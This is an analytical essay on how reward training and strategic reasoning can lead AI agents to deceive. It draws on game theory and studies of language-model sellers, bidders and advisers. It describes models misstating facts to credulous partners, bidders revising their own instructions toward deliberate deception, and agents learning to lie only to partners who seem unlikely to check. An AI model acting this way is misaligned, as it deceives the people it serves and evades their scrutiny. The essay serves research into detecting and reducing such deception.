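A seller can best-respond to a buyer without representing the buyer's beliefs. In the simplest case, its whole policy could be a table with two entries: say "good" if the item is good, and say "good" if it is bad. The seller can learn this table from reward alone. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent can learn from its own rewards which actions are worse whatever the others do, but must reason about the others' incentives to go further.

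A level-1 sender in the economists' models works out her message from a belief about the receiver, even in a game she has never played. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes an artificial agent of this kind. It offers to share a reward with a less sophisticated receiver, who tries to infer what sort of sender it is. Before choosing an offer, the agent simulates the receiver's beliefs and how he would act on them. An agent that had only learned which offers bring more reward could behave the same way throughout training.

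TurnTrout disputes a stronger claim, that trained agents come to aim at reward itself. He argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and these may have nothing to do with reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that pursue it as their main goal. He limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without having the agent plan using a model of the world. A reply in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* accepts that limit but argues that more capable systems will plan, and so will aim at reward even more than humans do unless their builders take great care to prevent it. The six-step argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns which policy earns the most reward.

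Some researchers define intention by behaviour, which avoids questions about what an AI system experiences. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) says an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it willing to choose a different policy. The agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes their decision, they believe the claim, the claim is false, and the agent doesn't believe it.

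To apply this test, suppose the buyer will buy no matter what the seller says. A level-1 sender with a slight preference for honesty would now tell the truth, so she had been lying to make the sale. The two-entry table would still output "good" for bad items. But if the developer resumed training with the sale guaranteed, lying would gain nothing, and the drift penalty would eventually bring the lying rate back to 1 per cent. The finished policy therefore fails the test on its own, but seems to pass when combined with its training process. This conclusion is inferred from the definition and depends on what counts as the agent.

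*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was designed as it was in order to cause it. On that view, the sale is intended, but the buyer's false belief may not be if the developer only wanted sales and didn't notice that deception was the easiest way to get them.

What a model writes before it acts may not settle the matter. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote private plans, announced an action and then chose one. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, the plan had already stated the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. But Shi and colleagues warn that a plan is itself generated text, so it shows self-reported premeditation and not verified intent.

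A player who plans to break an announcement also may not be planning to exploit anyone. In one game, players share a restaurant bill, and each has an incentive to order an expensive meal. Five copies of the model Llama-4-Maverick usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their announcements 98.4 per cent of the time, but each earned 2.99 on average, compared with 2.00 in equilibrium.

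Whether the trained seller represents the buyer's beliefs matters most when it meets a buyer unlike the one in training. Suppose the new buyer inspects every item. A seller that chooses its messages based on what the buyer knows can immediately predict that a lie will fail, while one that has only learned a habit will keep calling bad items good until new rewards change the habit.

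## What happens to lying when the partner learns or partners differ?

A developer who doesn't want a model to profit from a credulous partner can let the partner learn too. In the simplest method, the developer trains the agent against a frozen partner, then freezes the agent and trains the partner on the partner's own payoffs, and repeats. If each learner trains until it finds its best response, the two follow the level-k chain upwards from the credulous receiver, and where the chain leads depends on the game.

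### Taking turns

In the game with two places, lying and truth-telling alternate as they do from one level to the next. The process never settles, because both players return to where they started every four turns. Whichever player trained last wins every encounter. An agent that is honest when training stops may therefore be honest only because its last partner expected lies.

In the reporting game, each round of retraining adds *b* to the inflation, and the agent gets the action it wants only after it has retrained and before the partner does. If messages have an upper limit, the inflation stops growing there. In the five-number game, retraining reaches the equilibrium in the third round, whether the bias is 1 or 2.

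The seller game is more complicated if the developer penalises drift from the starting model, as in the earlier example, where the starting model lies about bad items 1 per cent of the time. The table shows the results when the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the buyer begins by believing everything. The last two columns are averages per item offered.

| Whose turn | What the learner settles on | Seller's sales | Buyer's gain |
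|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | calls 99.6% of bad items good | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Buyer | never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Seller | goes back to calling 1% of bad items good | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer | buys whatever she calls good | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Once the buyer stops listening, the seller gains nothing by lying, and the drift penalty moves her back towards honesty. Her honesty makes it worthwhile to believe her again, though the buyer will discover the change only if he tries a purchase now and then. Once he believes her, she goes back to lying. Without the drift penalty, the cycle stops after the second row, because the seller earns nothing whatever she says and so has no reason to stop calling everything good.

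With a heavier penalty, weighted at 0.2, the seller lies about 60 per cent of bad items. An item she calls good is then good with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.36), or 53 per cent, so the buyer still gains slightly by believing her, and retraining him changes nothing. The same is true for any weight of about 0.19 or more, which keeps her lying rate below two thirds. The penalty acts as a partial commitment to honesty, but at 0.2 the seller still lies almost as often as she can while being believed.

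### Keeping the earlier partners

When learners take turns, each one trains only against the latest version of the other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of methods that keep the old versions and train each new policy against a mixture of them. Putting all the weight on the latest version gives the turn-taking procedure. Weighting all versions equally gives fictitious play, an old method for finding equilibria. In the two-place game, each policy trained by fictitious play still always lies or always tells the truth, but the average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, an equal mix of the two.

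Such training resembles a cognitive hierarchy because every new policy responds to a mixture of lower levels. Lanctot and colleagues call one version of their method Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, after Camerer and colleagues' model. But they want policies that cope with many opponents, so they adjust the mixture's weights according to how well the policies perform instead of estimating how far people reason. Their level 0 also acts at random, so a developer would have to begin with a credulous partner to get the chain that starts from literal meaning.

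Mixing slows the growth of lies considerably. Suppose that in the reporting game the agent trains against all earlier partners with equal weight, and each new partner learns to subtract the agent's latest inflation in full. With squared losses, the agent's best inflation is *b* plus the average amount its partners subtract:

- Round 1: the only partner subtracts nothing, so the agent adds *b*.
- Round 2: the partners subtract 0 and *b*, so it adds 1.5*b*.
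- Round 3: they subtract 0, *b* and 1.5*b*, so it adds about 1.83*b*.

Round *k* adds *b*/*k* to the previous inflation. Total inflation after *k* rounds is *b*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*), which is 2.9*b* after ten rounds and 5.2*b* after a hundred. It keeps growing because the original credulous partner makes up a shrinking share of the mixture. If the developer held the credulous share at α, inflation would level off at *b*/α, as in Kartik and colleagues' equilibrium.

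These calculations assume that each learner finds a textbook best response, but training often also produces accidental habits. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in laser tag, a game where two players score by hitting each other with light beams, then swapped partners between otherwise identical training runs. Average rewards fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. When the agents were trained with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. Swapping partners made almost no difference in a game where players collected apples and had little need to respond to each other.

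Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other, raises the same problem for messages. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that Hanabi agents produced by level-k or cognitive hierarchy training played badly with partners they had not trained with. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all the levels at once, so that the partner one level below kept changing. When they trained one level at a time, each agent overfitted to the frozen agent below it and developed arbitrary conventions. Nobody in Hanabi gains by deceiving a teammate, so these results can't show how lying develops, but they suggest that agents retrained in turns might drift into a private code. The literal meaning of a message would then no longer show whether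 it misleads anyone.

### How many credulous partners make lying pay?

A developer can also leave the partners frozen but use several kinds. Suppose that a lie earns 1 more than honesty with a credulous partner and *c* less than honesty with a sceptical one, who catches the lie and imposes a cost. If a share *s* of partners are credulous and the agent can't tell them apart, lying earns *s* − *c*(1 − *s*) more than honesty on average. It therefore pays only when

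*s* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

When *c* is 1, lying is worthwhile if more than half of the partners are credulous. When *c* is 4, more than 80 per cent must be credulous. If only one partner in twenty is sceptical, *c* must exceed 19 to deter lying.

In this calculation, scepticism can make lying unprofitable only if the liar loses something when a receiver is sceptical. The strategic buyers in the seller game stay away, so *c* is zero. A developer who added many such buyers to the training pool would shrink the gain from lying but not turn it into a loss.

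With a drift penalty, the best lying rate changes gradually with the share of credulous partners instead of jumping at a threshold. In one example, the starting model lies 1 per cent of the time, the penalty weight is 0.2 and *c* is 4. If 90 per cent of partners are credulous, lying gains 0.5 on average and the best lying rate is 11 per cent. If 70 per cent are credulous, lying loses 0.5 on average and the best rate is below 0.1 per cent, so training makes the model more honest.

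The threshold also assumes that the agent can't tell partners apart. Suppose half of them are credulous and *c* is 4, which puts the threshold at 80 per cent, so lying to everyone does worse than honesty. Now suppose some clue, perhaps the way a partner asks questions, appears with 90 per cent of credulous partners and 10 per cent of sceptical ones. Among partners who show the clue, 90 per cent are credulous, so the best policy is to lie to them and be honest with everyone else. An agent following this policy lies in half of all conversations where it has the opportunity, whereas without the clue it would have learned not to lie at all. Adding sceptics to a training pool may therefore lead an agent to learn to recognise them.

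### Can credulous people survive?

The developer sets the share of each type of partner in a training pool. Outside the pool, people may become more careful after being cheated, or start cheating if they gain from it. *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (Conlisk, 2001) models a population whose members prey on one another using a skill that is costly. In this model, "tricksters" and "suckers" can coexist in the long run.

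A version with three types and invented numbers shows how. A trickster takes 1 from any sucker she meets, and no other encounter transfers anything. Being a trickster costs 0.3, being an avoider, whom nobody can trick, costs 0.1, and being a sucker costs nothing. If *t* is the share of tricksters and *s* the share of suckers, the average payoffs are:

- trickster: *s* − 0.3
- avoider: −0.1
- sucker: −*t*

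Tricksters, suckers and avoiders do equally well when they make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of people, respectively. Suckers survive because tricksters are rare enough that avoiders lose as much by being cautious as they gain.

Conlisk also found that raising the cost of a type does not change how common that type is. If the cost of trickery rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, tricksters remain at 10 per cent, because that is the share at which suckers and avoiders do equally well. Suckers double to 40 per cent and avoiders fall to 50 per cent. Successful tricks become twice as common, because there are twice as many suckers and each is as likely as before to meet a trickster.

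The result holds for any symmetric zero-sum game in which all the types are present before and after the change. Let the matrix *A* hold the payoffs between types, **x** their shares and **c** their costs. In equilibrium every type earns the same amount *v*, so *A***x** − **c** = *v***1**, where **1** is a column of ones. If costs change by Δ**c**, the shares must change so that

*A*Δ**x** = Δ**c** + Δ*v***1**.

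Multiplying both sides by Δ**x** makes the left side zero, because one type's gain is another's loss. The last term also becomes zero, because changes in shares add up to zero. This leaves Δ**x** · Δ**c** = 0, so if only one type's cost has changed, that type's share can't have changed.

A population need not settle at an equilibrium like this. Under the replicator dynamic, a common model in which a type's share grows when it earns more than average, the shares in the example circle around the equilibrium without approaching it. Tricksters multiply while suckers are plentiful, and avoiders then replace the suckers. With fewer victims, tricksters decline, and carelessness again carries little risk.

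Crawford expects coexistence for a different reason. He conjectures that sophisticated players would spread until all types earned about the same, and that credulous players could then persist because the sophisticated players' mixing protects them. If sophistication were costly, it would presumably stop spreading a little earlier, while sophisticated players still earned enough extra to cover the cost, and credulous players would still lose something.

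Deception is harder to sustain in games where people can gain by cooperating. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let both people's preferences and their ability to deceive evolve. Sophistication lowers a player's payoff but lets the player, in some encounters, deceive less sophisticated players about their preferences and intentions. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. In the working paper, Heller and Mohlin (2015) explain that newcomers can invade an inefficient population by imitating everyone else but cooperating among themselves. Under mild further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if a player gains less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception. When that cost is too low, cooperation can therefore break down without any stable population of deceivers replacing it. In zero-sum games every outcome is efficient,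 so the efficiency requirement rules nothing out. For rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin construct a stable mixture much like Conlisk's, in which higher levels beat lower ones and their gains just offset the losses from greater sophistication.

### Exploiting one partner and losing to the next

Poker programs provide the clearest measurements of how much a best response loses when the opponent is not the expected one. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) computed an approximate best response to each of seven programs for two-player Texas hold'em, after observing each program over about five million hands. They played each response against all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. Each response beat its own target, but most lost to nearly all the other programs. The response to a weak program called A80 won heavily against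 A80 but lost badly to A60, another weak program, which the near-equilibrium program beat without any special preparation.

Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the modelled strategy with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play whatever does the player the most damage. Solving this game gives a strategy close to equilibrium when *p* is near 0 and close to the best response when *p* is near 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that no other strategy with the same worst-case loss earns more against the modelled opponent. The table compares the two kinds of response for four of the targets. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

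| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so the restricted responses did about as well overall while still taking more from their targets. Against the two weakest programs, the restricted responses gave up most of the possible winnings because Johanson and colleagues had chosen *p* to keep the worst-case loss to about 100. Their calculations also show that a player who gives up a little of the gain against the target can avoid most of the risk.

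Lying in the game with two places offers no such gentle compromise. Suppose the places are equally valuable, the attacker picks one at random, and she lies with probability λ, where λ is at least one half. A credulous defender loses whenever she lies. A defender who knows λ inverts her message and loses only when she tells the truth. If she expects the credulous one with probability *p*, she wins with probability

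*p*λ + (1 − *p*)(1 − λ).

This rises with λ if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below it. She should therefore lie either every time or half the time. Lying half the time guarantees her an even chance against anyone. She should switch between the two at the pool threshold for *c* = 1, because always lying gains as much against the credulous defender as it loses against the other type. Poker allows finer compromises because a player can exploit an opponent in some situations and play safe in others.

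Ten years later, Lanctot and colleagues found a similar trade-off with learned policies in a small version of poker. Policies trained against mixtures of earlier opponents won more from a set of fixed programs than policies trained by a form of fictitious play, but ended up easier to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the policies trained against mixtures learned to recognise a weak opponent's flaws and adapt during play. A language model with that ability could start a conversation honestly and lie only after its partner showed signs of believing whatever it was told.

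## What have studies of trained language models found?

If the best-response argument is right, training by reward should make a sender lie more when its partner believes what it is told and lying increases the sender's reward. In the studies below, that partner is another language model with written instructions. A fair test requires a credulous partner, so it helps to know first how readily language models believe each other.

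### How readily do language models believe each other?

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents on three kinds of task. The agent had to find a safe download among websites carrying real malware, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change out of four that repaired a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised the agent. It had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

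Agents working alone solved about 71 per cent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91 per cent, and misleading advice cut it to 31 per cent. If agents who followed misleading advice always failed, and those who ignored it did as well as they would have alone, these figures imply that agents followed it about 57 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate from only 24 tasks, and the results varied widely. Misleading advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points in the website task but only 10 in the coding task.

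The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked to. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated actions recommended by misleading advisers at −0.47 on average and actions recommended by helpful advisers at 0.54. Like Crawford's credulous receivers, the agents often acted on a message without assessing it, though they seemed able to assess it. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human approval has made models too trusting, but they did not test this.

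They also tried two remedies: a sentence warning the agent that the advice might be manipulative, and a filter. The filter prompts the model separately for what the adviser recommends, how good that action looks and what it would do without advice, then weighs the answers. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, calculated from the changes they report.

| How the agent works | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
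|---|---|---|
| Alone | 71% | 71% |
| With advice, no warning | 31% | 91% |
| With advice and a warning | 49% | 76% |
| With advice and the filter | 67% | 74% |

Wary agents lose most of the benefit of good advice. Agents using the filter do hardly better than agents working alone, and the warning is never the best of the four options. If fewer than about a third of advisers are misleading, an agent solves the most tasks by hearing advice without a warning. Trust can therefore be a reasonable default, as it was for the investors who bought after hearing "good", but it becomes harmful when most advisers are misleading.

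Agents are more suspicious when they know what the sender wants. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models play a game in which a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car, and a receiver tries to estimate them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks per game. Both sides know each other's objectives. Depending on the model, receivers rejected 41 to 56 per cent of senders' claims, weighted by importance. True claims accounted for 5 to 22 percentage points of these totals, so some receivers rejected too much.

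The two experiments are not directly comparable, because some of the rejections in the used-car game followed a check that exposed a false claim and so required no insight into the sender's motives. But the contrast suggests that a model's credulity depends partly on the information in its instructions about the other side. Similarly, a 2025 study by Wu and others, which Robinson and colleagues cite, found that models weigh other people's incentives well in controlled tests but less well in realistic material such as online advertising.

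A developer who uses a language model as a training partner therefore can't assume that it is a level-0 receiver. The model will probably believe much of what it is told if its instructions omit the sender's motives, but it may be much harder to fool if they include what the sender stands to gain.

### How many steps do language models reason?

In the guessing game where players aim for two thirds of the average, people's first guesses average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which leading models guessed about 18. If level 0 guesses at random, that is between the level-2 guess of 22 and the level-3 guess of 15. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports that models trained to reason averaged about three steps in a repeat of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's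 guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people.

Such estimates are hard to trust because decades of published research contain solutions to these famous games. That research was probably in the models' training data, so a model may just reproduce the solutions. Zhang and Sarkar add that in many games several levels choose the same action. The game with two places has this problem, since attackers at levels 0 and 2 both tell the truth.

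They therefore built four games in which each level should make a different choice. In one, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive that amount. A player gets 24 extra points for asking for exactly two fewer than the other, and 8 extra for asking for exactly one fewer. If level 0 asks for 70, then level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

Zhang and Sarkar had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, play four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When told how the opponent reasoned, the models generally responded at the right level, even when this took up to ten steps. In one game, however, the tenth step can't be confirmed because the level-10 choice is the same as the level-0 choice. When the models instead had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount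 that varied across games. They usually went wrong by taking too many or too few steps rather than by miscalculating the best response.

The depth of these models' reasoning evidently depends more on what they believe about the opponent than on a fixed trait. Such a model, acting as the sender, could work out how to lie to a credulous receiver without any training, as long as it knew the receiver was credulous. It might misjudge a receiver whose credulity it had to infer. Both conclusions about senders go beyond the evidence, because none of the four games involves messages.

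Teo found much more rigid behaviour in an older family of models, Qwen 2.5. The models' level of reasoning depended on their size, and they didn't revise their play as a game went on. In a repeated game where four players contribute to a shared pot, people gradually contribute less. The models kept their contributions flat or raised them, and didn't hold back in the last round even when Teo told them it was the last. The best-response argument depends on a forgetful partner, one that never revises its view of the sender. But Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the final round, so developers can't assume that models will be this rigid.

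Researchers can also describe a model as a mixture of levels, as *CHBench* (2025) does with levels 0 to 3. Zhang and Sarkar report that adding higher levels did not improve the mixture's fit. The mixture describes the choices a model made against the opponents it faced. Evidence from Zhang and Sarkar's own games suggests the mixture could change if a prompt described those opponents differently.

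### How much do models deceive before training in the game?

Finding that a model lies after training does not show that training caused the lying, because the model may have lied before. Some studies measure only this earlier behavior. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), for example, places off-the-shelf models in a one-shot game based on Crawford and Sobel's model and lets them write whatever they like, without training them in the game.

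Models' initial behavior differs widely. In the used-car game and its variants, the sender gains by making some facts look better than they are. GPT-4.1-mini left out about half of the facts but hardly ever misstated any, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 misstated many. Lying did not guarantee a higher payoff. On a scale from −1 to 1, Grok and Kimi earned 0.52 on average and GPT-4.1-mini earned 0.46, but Gemini 3 Flash, which also misstated facts, earned only 0.45.

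Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models. When claims carried no penalty and the receiver could not check them, the sender misstated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and instead left out unfavourable facts. These senders had no training in the game and responded only to rules they had read, as a level-1 sender would.

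Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in eight models across four kinds of conversation. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over a set of items in a task that Lewis and colleagues published in 2017. On average, a judging model classified 26 per cent of turns as deceptive, although nobody had told the speakers to deceive.

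They also compared two Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives belief misalignment, which is higher the more the listener is misled. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute values.

| Model | House viewing | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
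|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before instruction tuning | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 8B, after | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 70B, before | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 70B, after | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks but often increases it where deceiving helps the speaker. The house-viewing scores support this, but in the bargaining task instruction tuning reduced deception in the smaller model and left it unchanged in the larger one. Prompting models to maximise their own payoff in the bargaining task also reduced deception in most cases. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models may have been poor at strategic lying in this task.

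These findings are a weak test of the best-response argument, because instruction tuning covers a very wide range of requests and does not train a model to sell houses to one unchanging buyer. But they mean that a developer who starts with an instruction-tuned model may have a seller that already misleads people.

### Training a seller to arrange house viewings

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the non-instruction-tuned version of the smaller Llama model to play the house seller. The unsuspecting buyer did not learn during this training. The house lacked three of the five features a buyer might want, so the seller would often have had something to gain by lying. How much it gained depended on which features the buyer wanted.

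Some runs rewarded the seller for success at the task, some penalised it for belief misalignment, and some did both. The training methods were KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, and REINFORCE and PPO, which reinforce successful replies that the model produces itself. A comparison model was trained only to imitate a filtered set of conversations.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
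|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, task reward and penalty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, penalty only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, penalty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training for task reward alone is the closest test of the best-response argument, and it barely raised the deception score. The score went from 0.42 to 0.44, while scores for individual conversations had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The baseline is uncertain because Abdulhai and colleagues give the same untrained Llama a house-viewing score of 0.37 in their comparison of the eight models. From that baseline, the increase would be 0.07, which is still modest.

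This is at most weak evidence against the argument, because the training did not work. The seller's task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so it did not learn a best response to the buyer. The failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of lies to learn from, since models deceived buyers in more than a third of their turns in this task.

Another possibility is that lying earned little extra in this task, in which case the argument would not predict much more lying. The seller from the imitation run earned as much as the untrained one while misleading the buyer much less. If deception brought in many viewings, one would expect that seller to earn less. Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure how much a given lie changed the chance of a viewing, which would have settled the question.

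The penalties reduced deception. The headline reduction of 77.6 per cent compares the PPO seller with the instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 0.49. The reduction is about 74 per cent compared with the untrained model that Abdulhai and colleagues started from. The KTO runs are a better measure of the penalty's effect because they hold the method constant. In those runs, adding the penalty to the task reward lowered misalignment from 0.44 to 0.29.

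The PPO run gave no reward for success, so it did not test whether a penalty can outweigh the temptation to lie. A seller whose only aim is to keep the buyer's beliefs accurate has no conflict of interest. The run that combined this aim with a reward for success ended with more than twice as much misalignment, but it also used a different training method, so the conflict of interest may not fully explain the difference.

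Telling models to be truthful was less reliable. Gemma 2's score in the house task fell from 0.48 to 0.33 when the prompt asked for truthfulness, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, in which a business-directed reward produced no clear increase in deception, leaves a similar doubt. Neither null result shows that a model would stay honest with a credulous buyer once it had fully learned to maximise its reward. But they suggest that a modest amount of training with an incentive to deceive need not make a model much more deceptive than it was at the start.

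### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, report a stronger effect. They had models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, ranging from technology consulting to retail. Each of two bidders had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timetable. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them using only their public statements. After a session, the bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues allowed one such revision and did not change any model's weights.

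The client never changes and cannot see the private profiles, so bidders can easily mislead it. It differs slightly from the credulous receiver of the level-k models because it has to compare rival claims instead of acting on one sender's message. The bidder's only goal is to be chosen. An auditor, also played by GPT-4o but with access to the profiles, counts deceptive claims afterwards.

The next table averages the results for the six models. In half the runs, the instructions explicitly allowed deception, and in the other half they did not mention it.

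| Stage and instructions | Contracts won | Sessions with a falsehood | Deceptive claims per session | Turns with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision, deception not mentioned | 6% | 88% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Before revision, deception allowed | 7% | 94% | 3.6 | 67% |
| After revision, deception not mentioned | 37% | 94% | 3.7 | 63% |
| After revision, deception allowed | 41% | 95% | 3.8 | 76% |

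Deception rose on all three measures, but the bidders were already lying in most sessions, so the share of sessions with a falsehood had little room to grow. The share of turns with deception rose more, but it is hard to interpret. The figures from before revision come from sessions in which each bidder made a single statement, so by Ying and colleagues' definitions the last column should match the share of sessions with a falsehood, but it is much lower.

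The second and third rows of the table suggest that extra lying does not explain the extra wins. Bidders who had permission to deceive but had not revised their instructions won 7 per cent of contracts, while bidders who had revised their instructions but had no such permission won 37 per cent, with almost the same amount of deception. The revision must have improved something else, perhaps the bidders' choice of claims or how clearly they addressed the client's needs. Some of the improvement could be more effective lying, which a count of false claims would not measure.

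Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to favour honest strategies when they revised their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. The auditor nevertheless counted more than five deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi in this condition, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims. Either the bidders lied more when told to be honest, or the auditor treated enthusiastic salesmanship as deception. Ying and colleagues report that the auditor generally agreed with human annotators, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

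The bidders' written reflections are better evidence that some of the deception was deliberate. After a revision without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception 80 per cent of the time and Qwen 60 per cent. Bidders in this condition also recognised all the deception that the auditor had found in their statements. When Ying and colleagues encouraged deception, Gemini recognised only 67 per cent of what the auditor found, and Qwen 70 per cent.

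They describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a few newcomers with a different strategy could not beat. A single revision by one bidder cannot establish that. A proper test would add honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones and check whether the honest bidders won fewer contracts. Gemini's perfect record under honest guidance makes the result hard to predict.

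The experiment fits part of the best-response account. The bidders faced a fixed client who could not check their claims, and they adopted strategies that won more often, many of them openly deceptive. But they found those strategies by reflecting on a session rather than by trial and error, and most of the lying was present from the start.

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, belief misalignment, does not count honest persuasion as deception, because a seller who persuades the buyer with accurate information lowers the score. It also matched human judgment fairly well when twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.67 with the share of turns that a judging model labeled deceptive.

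### Would the same behaviour work on sceptical partners or people?

Ying and colleagues took strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Bidders without a revised strategy won 11 to 22 per cent of the new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after being encouraged to deceive when revising their strategies, while Qwen won 67 per cent after being encouraged to be honest. The deceptive strategies therefore carried over to new contracts, but the client was still GPT-4o, and nobody had tried them on a warier one.

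Abdulhai and colleagues tested their sellers on new conversations of the same kind. The people in their study read and rated transcripts, and did not have to decide whether to view a house. Their ratings show that people can recognise the deception from outside the conversation, but not whether the same people would have been deceived as buyers.

Experiments with untrained models suggest that success would depend heavily on the partner. In the game about used cars and other goods, Kimi misstated facts freely and was the most successful sender when there were 12 facts. With 24 facts, receivers caught its lies more often and Grok overtook it. The sender that did best against one receiver did not always do best against another.

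A warning can also reduce advisers' incentive to mislead. By the rough calculation above, it would reduce the share of misleading advice that Robinson and colleagues' agents follow from 57 to 32 per cent. If advisers faced a penalty whenever an agent disbelieved them, the pool threshold implies that they would benefit from misleading unwarned agents unless the penalty exceeded about 1.3 times the gain from success. A penalty of about half that gain would be enough to deter them from misleading warned agents.

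Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve a receiver without changing the senders. They told Grok how often the most successful receivers in their tournament had checked each kind of claim, then had it judge the original messages again. Its average payoff rose by 3.6 per cent, mainly because it spent less on checking, not because it judged the claims more accurately. The senders had no chance to respond, which they could have done by learning which claims the new receiver rarely checked and lying in those instead.
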